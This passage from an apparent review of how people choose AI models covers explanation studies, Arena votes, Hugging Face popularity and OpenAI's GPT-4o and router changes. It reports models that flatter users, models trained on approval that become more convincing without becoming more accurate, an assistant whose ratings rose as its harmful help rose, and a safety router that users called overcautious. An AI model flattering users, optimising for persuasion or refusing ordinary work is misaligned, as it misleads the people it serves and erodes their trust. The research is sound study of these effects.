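Newer experiments mostly support the finding that people overlook flaws they have not been told about. In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 participants rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each judgement came with five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI similarly. If all five showed a person close to the tracks, the AI was presumably using distance. If they also shared a background, it was presumably using the background too, even though it was irrelevant.

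Participants did not rate the AI lower for using the background, even though an instruction video had warned them that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, not a significant difference. For distance, which does matter, the average was 60.1 when it stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. When the background stayed the same, only five of the 59 participants rated the AI at least five points lower, while 14 rated it at least five points higher.

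Müller and Klausing note that earlier studies of such explanations had more success, but that those explanations usually isolated a single feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Here participants had to notice what several pictures had in common and then conclude that it was a bad sign, as a herder looking at five pictures of cows on grass would have to do.

Accurate information can even make a flaw harder to notice. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time, though predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time. Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the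 model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. Participants with the full display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than participants with the shortest display did. Of the 28 participants with the shortest display, 12 reported problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. No participant fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

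The experiment shows that a developer can make a bad candidate more attractive without saying anything false, which corresponds to raising $a$, the amount a hidden trait adds to a model's appeal, in the earlier calculation of choosing by appearance. It doesn't show that a full and honest explanation does harm, because the researchers deliberately left out the measures that would have exposed the model, such as how much each feature counted.

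Poor explanations can also be worse than none. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied a classifier's answers and then tried to predict its decisions, in tasks that included a biased classifier for telling huskies from wolves. Their predictions were less accurate with uninformative explanations than with no explanations.

Many user studies of newer tools don't measure whether people can find flaws. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants matched a highlighted part of a picture to one of several candidate explanations, which tests whether people can recognise a concept. *FaCT* (2025) collected 38 responses on how interpretable a network's concepts were. The study in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) looks more like a choice of model. In it, 65 graduate students compared heat maps from three differently trained models and picked the most comprehensible. Choosing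 a model this way uses the comprehensibility of its heat maps as a proxy for its quality.

None of these newer experiments repeats the paired choice that the crowd workers made in 2016, so they do not overturn that result. They suggest that it holds for obvious flaws but should not be extended to less obvious ones.

### Language models and automatic searches

Language models can explain their own answers in words, which are easier to read than heat maps. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that these self-explanations help predict how a model will behave. It also finds that some explanations cite a feature that had no influence on the answer, while others omit a feature that did. Both errors matter when choosing between models, and a user could easily miss an omission because nothing in the explanation reveals it. Better predictions of behaviour also do not show that people would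 choose the better of two models.

Programs can do part of the search for unknown flaws. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers that starts from a list of possible shortcuts, such as a word that tends to appear with a particular label. For each one, the program looks at training examples that contain the word but have a different label. If the classifier gives the associated label to these examples much more often than to examples without the word, it probably relies on the word, and the program then tests this with altered texts. A user could receive a short list of suspected flaws for each candidate classifier.

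The first check needs exceptions to the pattern. In the newsgroup collection, the program would have only two, which are the training posts about Christianity that contain "Posting".

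## Experiments in which people choose by watching or talking to models

Users can also judge a model by watching what it does or by talking to it, without any explanation of how it works. In an experiment with game-playing agents, people chose better when they saw two agents handle the same situation. Votes on chat models broadly match test scores, but voters also favour long answers. People also rate a model more highly when it takes their side in a conflict.

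### Selecting clips of one agent

A game-playing agent makes thousands of moves, far more than anyone will watch before choosing it. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, selects a few short clips of a single agent. It relies on the agent's Q-values, which estimate how much reward each possible move will eventually bring. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, used a version that measures the importance of a situation $s$ by the gap between the best move and the second-best:

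$$\text{Im}(s) = Q_{\text{best}}(s) - Q_{\text{second}}(s).$$

Suppose a frog is about to be hit by a car. Hopping forward has a Q-value of 0.9 and the next-best move has 0.2, so the situation scores 0.7, the difference between them, and the program shows it. On an empty road, where the two best moves have Q-values of 0.52 and 0.50, the situation scores 0.02 and the program leaves it out.

In a preliminary experiment, Amitai and Amir found that clips of agents' critical moments helped people compare agents of very different skill. The clips are less useful for comparing two good agents, because both may have the same critical moments and make the same correct move in each. Their clips then look alike even if the agents play the rest of the game differently. If the clips show different situations, the viewer can't tell what each agent would have done in the other's situation.

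### Showing where two agents part

Amitai and Amir instead propose an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, which runs two agents together. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and at every step the program checks which move the other would make. When the moves differ, the program lets the second agent play on separately for a few steps, records where it ends up, and then resumes the leader's game. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

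This produces far more disagreements than anyone can watch, so the program ranks them by where they lead. It first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. The value $V(s)$ of a situation is the sum of the two agents' ratings of it, where each rating is the agent's highest Q-value there. If the leader ends up in situation $s_L$ and the second agent in $s_D$, the importance of the disagreement is

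$$|V(s_L) - V(s_D)|.$$

Two cars that overtake on different sides and end up in the same place score zero. If both agents rate the leader's final position at 0.9 and the second agent's at 0.3, the score is 1.2.

The formula favours differences in skill over differences in goals. Suppose each agent rates its own final position at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3. The ratings for each position add up to 1.2, so the disagreement scores zero and the program will probably leave it out. Yet a user choosing between a fast driver and a cautious one may need to see this kind of disagreement.

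### Choosing the better Frogger player

Amitai and Amir tested both algorithms on Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and a river. An expert agent scored about 110,000 points on average. An agent that was worse at seeing oncoming cars scored 55,000, and one with half as much training as the expert scored 50,000. Each average comes from only ten games, so the order of the two weaker agents is less certain.

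The 74 participants, recruited online, tried to pick the better agent in each of the three possible pairs and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent, while the other saw DISAGREEMENTS videos, which showed both agents on the screen at once. Every video contained five clips.

Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS struggled to identify the better agent. Their comments suggest that they were put off because the expert seemed indecisive, and one wrote that the weaker agent seemed to have a plan. Amitai and Amir think this was due to a single clip in which the expert's frog jumped between floating logs without apparent purpose. One unrepresentative clip out of five may therefore have affected participants' choices more than a twofold difference in score did.

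Participants who saw DISAGREEMENTS chose the better agent significantly more often in all three pairs, but the two groups did not differ significantly in confidence. Although a study of this size could miss a small difference, people who saw the less useful clips evidently had little sense that they were choosing badly. A developer therefore can't check whether a display works by asking users how sure they are.

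The experiment does not show which part of DISAGREEMENTS helped. Its videos used different clips than the HIGHLIGHTS videos did, and they also put both agents in the same picture. That second change alone may have made comparison easier.

### Recognising what a driver values

In a second experiment, 45 people compared agents that drove on a simulated motorway. All the agents earned rewards for avoiding collisions. One also earned rewards for speed and for keeping far behind the car in front, another for keeping away from all nearby vehicles, and a third for speed and for using the right-hand lane. Participants saw both kinds of video and said which agent showed a given trait more strongly.

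DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of agents, but mostly because of bad luck with the HIGHLIGHTS clips. All the clips of the agent that kept away from other vehicles happened to show it in the right-hand lane, so it looked as if it preferred that lane. On one question about another pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though not significantly. One agent in that pair kept far behind other cars, but the DISAGREEMENTS clips showed it in an empty lane, where it could drive fast, which made it look less careful about distance than it was.

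Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task, and participants had no clear preference between the two. The ranking formula may have made DISAGREEMENTS less effective, because these agents differed more in their goals than in their skill.

Viewers also have to guess how an agent will behave in situations the clips don't show. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) asked 147 people to study examples of an agent's behaviour and then predict its actions in new situations. The agent moved around a grid in one task and chose drugs for a simulated patient in the other. A viewer can work out the agent's goal and predict the action that would serve it, or assume the agent will repeat what it did in similar situations. People used different approaches in different contexts, and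 examples chosen to suit their approach sometimes improved their predictions. A format that works for one kind of agent may therefore fail for another.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the behaviour of whole teams of agents in diagrams that show which agents completed which tasks and in what order. In two user studies, these summaries and the paper's explanations helped people answer more questions about the teams correctly. The studies tested how well people understood the teams, but participants did not have to choose between them.

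### Blind votes on chat models

With chat models, users can make their own contrasting examples by sending the same question to two models. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, has run such comparisons since 2023. A visitor types a question, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

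Each vote concerns one exchange, but together the votes produce a rating for each model, and developers and users can choose models by these ratings. A simple win rate would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}.$$

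A lead of 100 points means that a model should win 64% of votes against its opponent, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

Votes may reward the look of an answer as well as its content. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the team behind the site, added differences in length and formatting to the ranking formula, and the ranking changed. Length had by far the largest effect, according to Arena. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment.

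A larger study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analyzed 137,293 votes in French from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. It controlled for differences between the models and for other features of the answers, such as length and vocabulary. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival then had 11% better odds of winning, which turns an even chance into about 53%. A more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%.

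These advantages are small for a single vote, but they can move a model a long way in a crowded ranking. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the site's public ranking in July 2026, which has its own style adjustment, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th by raw votes to first after adjustment, while one version of Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th.

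Adjusting the ranking for formatting and other features does not necessarily improve it. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across the 38 models in both, the raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, a difference that could easily be chance, and 0.64 after adjusting for every feature. Good models may write clearer and fuller answers, in which case the adjustment removes some of what makes them good.

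Separating style from quality requires controlling the answers being rated, so *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) gave crowd workers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

### Votes on ten models with the same origin

The votes closest to a choice among pretrained models come from an experiment in autumn 2026. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same pretrained language model and up to six days each to turn it into a useful assistant. People then compared the ten assistants blind, at a conference and online. The comparison also included, as a reference, an assistant that NVIDIA, the pretrained model's developer, had made from the same model.

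Huang and colleagues used 12 benchmarks to measure how much of the gap between the pretrained model and NVIDIA's assistant each new assistant had closed. This progress correlated with the raw human ratings at 0.73. Voters ranked NVIDIA's assistant first and the assistant with the best benchmark results second, so anyone who followed the votes would have chosen well by this standard.

How closely the human ratings agreed with benchmarks depended on the ability tested. The ratings correlated at 0.95 with one benchmark of everyday chat questions, which a language model grades, but at only 0.10 with a mathematics competition. The assistant that did best in that competition came eighth of ten in the human ratings. It reasoned at such length that it sometimes reached the site's limit before answering.

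Voters here also tended to choose the longer answer, which won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share ranged from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. This doesn't prove that voters were wrong, since the lowest-rated assistant typically wrote only 61 tokens, and many of its answers may have left out something useful.

The votes did not reflect a serious difference in safety. The assistant trained by Grok 4.7 ranked second of the ten after adjustment for style, but it refused only 63% of harmful requests on a standard test, compared with 99% for NVIDIA's assistant. It also gave more harmful help than the original pretrained model. Voters mostly asked for things like analysis, explanations, facts and advice, so they had little chance to notice the difference.

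In a draft paper on Arena, the economist Caoui offers further evidence that users respond to ability. Caoui estimates that improvements in models' intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain in welfare, and for 71% in coding. Other qualities account for the rest.

### Testing many variants in private

Developers can also use the votes to decide which model to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let developers test several anonymous variants of a model and publish a score for only one of them. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025.

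The best of many noisy scores is usually too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much two scores can differ by chance. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average.

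Arena replied that the spread of the variants in this simulation was arbitrary. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not conflict. By Arena's analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes inflates the best score by about 11 points, and the effect disappears as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has models on the site.

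A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a model's rating has a standard error of about six points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. The larger gains in the simulation come mainly from real differences between the variants. Arena regards finding the best variant as a benefit of private testing.

Votes identify the variant that people like most, which may not be the most accurate. Collecting new votes removes the part of a score that was due to luck, but if a harmful trait attracts voters, it will attract the new voters too, so its effect on the score remains.

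There is some evidence that developers can train models to suit the preferences of Arena's users. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a test built from similar questions, but brought limited benefits elsewhere. Arena objects that this test has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

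*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's rules as of April 2026, still allows developers to test several private variants. Arena now treats a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This corrects for lucky early scores, but the developer still chooses which variant to release after seeing how much people liked each one.

### Models that take the user's side

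Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily, can both attract people and harm them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 participants in total.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chat model for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that they instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

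The table shows how people who got the approving version differed from those who got the disapproving one. Participants rated quality from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the response | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 points | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 points | +43% | −21% |
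| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 points | +25% | −10% |

In the live chats, participants who talked to the approving version also trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. Many participants called their model fair or objective, about equally often for both versions. A user may therefore pick a sycophantic model while believing its advice is impartial.

Each participant in these experiments saw only one version, so nobody chose between models. A person who saw both might notice the flattery and distrust it. The alternative was also unusually harsh. It had instructions to disapprove of whatever the user had done, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect dislike of that version rather than a taste for flattery. Users choosing among real models would more likely compare the flattering one with a model that approves of some actions and criticises others.

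### Training on people's approval

If people approve of attractive but wrong answers, training a model on their approval can make them more likely to accept its wrong answers. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this with reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks, giving human evaluators only a few minutes to check each answer. After training on human feedback, the models were better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

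In the second stage of a more recent experiment by Huang and colleagues, each AI agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten assistants then came closer to NVIDIA's in style-adjusted ratings, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. Their benchmark results hardly changed, and the assistants that gained most in the ratings were not the ones that gained most on the benchmarks.

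The assistant that had ranked last rose the most. Its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its gap to NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35. Another assistant, trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, gained 68 points in voters' ratings, while its score for giving harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Someone choosing by the new ratings would have been more likely to pick this assistant, even though it had become less safe.

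Longer answers don't explain all the gains, because one assistant gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. The best of the ten cut its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305 and was still rated level with NVIDIA's. The agents could also use other training data, so the votes may not have caused every change. Still, the results show that user ratings can rise without any matching improvement on independent tests.

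### Helping people choose

Appearance may matter less when people spend longer with a model. In the French votes, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30% better odds of winning after a single question, but only 7% after a longer conversation. This analysis controlled for other formatting but not for length or vocabulary. When Zilinskas and colleagues also controlled for those, the figures fell to 16% and 3%. The advantage of a varied vocabulary barely changed. But users chose whether to continue, so those who had longer conversations may have been less impressed by bold text from the start.

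Wu and Aji had crowd workers and language models rate accuracy separately from other qualities, to stop good style from hiding mistakes. This made the language models much better judges, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgments. People who can't tell that a statement is false will not rate its accuracy correctly, even when asked to rate it separately.

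In the second of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. Its influence was also the same whether its tone was friendly or neutral.

The Frogger experiment gives more support to showing users where the candidates disagree. With chat models, the developer could include requests that ordinary users would not think to make. Someone choosing between the Grok-trained assistant and NVIDIA's would then have seen one of them help with harmful requests that the other refused. None of these experiments tested this approach with chat models, and users would still have to judge for themselves which of two conflicting factual answers is true.

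## Records of how people choose models in practice

Developers and ordinary users choose among trained models every day, mostly without anyone checking how well they choose. Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models, publishes download counts, which are a partial record of the models developers choose. The best record for ordinary users comes from ChatGPT, because OpenAI has changed how people select its models several times since 2025.

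### How developers pick models on Hugging Face

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 people who had each published at least four models on the site. The interviewees described similar ways of choosing. They first decide whether any existing model could do the job within limits on size, speed and licence. They then look for a suitable network design and a pretrained model that uses it, often from a large company such as Google or Meta. Some download several candidates, fine-tune them and compare the results before putting one into use.

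Developers choose which models to consider largely by popularity. Almost all of those interviewed thought it was important, and most used it as a sign that other developers trusted the model. One said that a model with many downloads was a good place to start.

Developers rely on popularity partly because they lack better information. Ten of the 12 complained of missing details, such as the training data or the licence, and nine said that a model's real performance often differed from its publisher's claims. Jiang and colleagues also examined 63,182 models copied from the site in August 2022. Even for the best-documented type of task, only 17% of models came with performance figures in a standard format that a program could read. The ninth most downloaded model on the site, a version of SpanBERT with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no model card, the page where a publisher describes a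 model.

The people interviewed were among the site's most active contributors. Less experienced developers probably test fewer candidates and depend on popularity even more.

Popular models tend to have better documentation. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared the most popular 10% of 66,909 models with the least popular 80%. The popular ones had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and source code. Good documentation may attract users, but publishers also have more reason to document a model that is already popular. A code example helps a developer run the model but gives little evidence of how well it will work on the developer's own data.

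According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 2,875 of the site's 1.88 million models, or about one in 650, accounted for half of all downloads. Download counts are an imperfect measure of use because, as *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out, a company may download a model once and serve many people from its own copy, while automated software tests may download the same small model repeatedly. The report found, however, that downloads correlate strongly with the other available data on use.

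### Whether less popular models would have served better

Concentration could mean that developers have found the best models, or that they cannot find better ones. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen tested this in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026), using more than 2,000 models from four families. Each family consists of a base model and the versions fine-tuned from it, so its members cost about the same to run. The test had 2,500 questions, split evenly among science, common sense, general knowledge, programming and school mathematics.

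Kahana and colleagues found that in every model family and on every subject they tested, some little-used model beat all the popular ones. In the Llama family, the best popular model got 83.2% of the mathematics questions right and the best little-used one got 96.0%. In the Mistral family, the figures were 40.6% and 80.7%. More than 90% of these "hidden gems" lacked documentation of the ability they excelled at, so a developer browsing the site had no way to spot them.

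The gains are somewhat too large because of the optimizer's curse, since the researchers used the same questions to find the winners and to measure their lead. With 500 questions per subject, luck alone could put the top scorer among several hundred equally good models five points or more above its true accuracy, though giving every model the same questions reduces the effect. In the two Qwen families, no gain exceeded 5.5 points, and many were much smaller. Luck cannot explain the largest gains in mathematics, but some of the winners may have been trained on the same or similar questions.

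The results also give a reason to choose models by popularity. The table shows the percentage of all questions that a developer's model would answer correctly under each of four ways of choosing it.

| Family | Random model | Best popular model | Winner of a ten-question trial | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 58.8 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 59.9 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1 | 55.6 | 65.6 | 69.6 |
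| Llama 8B | 60.1 | 71.3 | 66.5 | 74.7 |

Choosing the best popular model was 11 to 18 points better than choosing at random, since many uploads are poor or broken. In three of the four families, it also came within 3.4 points of the best model available. Testing every model on ten questions and keeping the top scorer would have done worse in those three families, because ten questions are too few to tell hundreds of candidates apart. The short test did better only in the Mistral family, where many fine-tuned versions beat the original.

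Kahana and colleagues offer a more efficient search. It gives every model the same few questions, immediately cuts the number of models to 100, and then tests those that remain on more and more questions. With an average of 50 questions per model, it usually found one of the top few. For the Llama family, that still means running more than 600 models and marking about 31,000 answers. A developer with an unusual task would also have to write the questions. The popular choice is therefore reasonable for a general-purpose model, but a developer who needs one particular skill could gain a lot by searching.

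### An update that test users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI chose between two versions of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, largely based on what users preferred. It reversed the decision within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

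The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

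OpenAI therefore gave favourable numbers more weight than a vague unease, and finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

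This case resembles the earlier calculation in which a hidden trait makes a model more attractive and less valuable. Laboratory evidence on flattery suggests the same pattern, but here a company with hundreds of millions of users made the mistake in a real release. OpenAI gives no figures for the A/B test, so the strength of users' preference is unknown. User feedback also helped expose the problem once everyone had the update, so people's reactions had some value as evidence, but a small trial had not been enough to bring out the negative ones.

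OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. That is a good argument for offering a choice of personalities, but such a choice would not necessarily have prevented the April failure, since users offered both versions might well have picked the flattering one.

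### The router and the return of the picker

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and made it the default for all logged-in users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe it as a single system that switches automatically between models. A router sent simple requests to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Subscribers could still select the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, manually, but GPT-4o and the other older models disappeared from the picker. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out on his blog that OpenAI provided no transition period, and that people who reopened an old GPT-4o chat got GPT-5 instead.

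Many users objected to losing GPT-4o and to the router. One company founder told Fortune (2025) that routing felt like magic when it worked and broken when it did not. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied routers, suspected that ChatGPT's router sometimes sent parts of the same request to different models, but he could not confirm it.

OpenAI gave way within days, and on August 12 it let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", put GPT-4o back in the picker for all paying users, and added a setting that showed several other old models. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected most users to want Auto.

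The launch of GPT-5 shows how much a default matters. The Decoder reports that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% before the launch to 7% with the router. Among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, who could already choose reasoning models in their picker, it rose from 7% to 24%.

The comparison does not isolate the router's effect, because OpenAI changed the models at the same time and soon raised subscribers' usage limits. The Plus figure also combines requests that the router sent to the reasoning model with requests from people who selected it themselves. Still, the sevenfold increase among free users is hard to explain without the router.

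We cannot tell from these shares whether the people who stayed with the fast model chose badly. Someone who wants a recipe or a short email gains little from a model that thinks for a minute first. Others may not have known what the names in the picker meant. To tell these cases apart, we would have to compare the answers people got with those the other model would have given, and usage shares don't include that information.

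### Why free users lost the router

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. After that, their requests went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. WIRED first reported the change in *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025).

OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice". But the change removed an automatic upgrade for free users and gave them no new option, since they could already request reasoning manually.

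WIRED's reporting suggests other motives. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, apparently because reasoning models are slow and most people do not want to wait, even for a better answer. Reasoning models also cost more to run, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the change mainly as a way to save money. The two explanations are compatible, since a fast model is cheaper to run and more popular with impatient users.

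If free users went back to their old habits, the share using a reasoning model will have fallen back towards 1%. Some of them will now be getting worse answers than before, and they may never notice because they see only the fast model's answer.

The episode also bears on the theory that competition for users protects them. People who stop using a product put pressure on its developer, and OpenAI seems to have responded here. But these users were reacting to the delay, which they could notice at once, and their pressure pushed OpenAI towards speed. Accuracy is harder to see, so users may exert much less pressure to improve it.

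### The people who kept choosing GPT-4o

Most users took the default, but a minority made an effort to keep one model. OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. To give its newer models the same appeal, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and later let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

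On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. The figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could select it, because free users did not have it in their model picker. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, so if OpenAI counted all its users, 0.1% would be several hundred thousand people.

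In August 2025 Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, but most users got 15 days. Businesses and universities could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's help page (OpenAI (2026)).

Users protested against the removal of GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts, and 27% expressed some attachment to the model, such as treating it as a companion. Other people objected for practical reasons, because they had learned the model's quirks, refined their instructions over months and built their work around its particular output. One called losing it without warning "a huge blow to business". Users also repeatedly described the removal as a loss of choice and control.

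A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Roughly 30% concerned people's experiences of GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and 11% concerned the campaign itself. Other themes included the length of notice periods and whether users have a right to keep a model they rely on. People who post under a protest hashtag are self-selected, so these percentages describe the movement and not GPT-4o's users in general.

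Users' strong loyalty to a model does not prove that they chose well. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) used a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models to test one of the protesters' central claims, that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. It found that empathy had not changed, but something else had. The paper proposes that the backlash may have been grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about ability. It also cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. An April 2025 update had also made GPT-4o very flattering, although OpenAI had withdrawn that version.

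People also valued things other than empathy. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, one user praised GPT-4o's critiques of fiction for catching symbolism and irony, and complained that GPT-5 had pretended to read a story. A writer can judge such differences fairly well. Switching models also takes work, so someone who has built a working process around one model has a good reason to keep it, even if another is better on average.

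The people who accepted each new default may not have chosen any better than those who switched away from it, and many of them probably never compared the models. OpenAI's figures show that few people switch from a default and that some of those people care a great deal about which model they use. Finding out which group got the better model for its purposes would require measuring the results of their work or the effects on their lives.

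### When ChatGPT overrides the user's choice

The model a user picks is not always the one that answers. In September 2025, users noticed that a different model was answering some of the messages they had sent to GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the router might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. It worked message by message, and each switch was temporary.

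OpenAI first presented such routing as a safeguard for moments of acute distress, but The Decoder pointed out that Turley's statement covered a much wider range of conversations. The switch was also hard to notice because ChatGPT named the active model only if the user asked.

On October 3, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, which replies faster than the reasoning model that had been receiving them. The change applied to people who had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress and to direct people to crisis services when appropriate, and said that it now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did.

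Subscribers objected that they were paying for one model and getting another. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who argued that adults should be free to choose a model that suits their risk tolerance, and who called the picker "basically UI theater". The Decoder reported that some neurodivergent people had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and needed it to behave consistently. They said it reacted overcautiously to neutral statements and lost track of the conversation more often.

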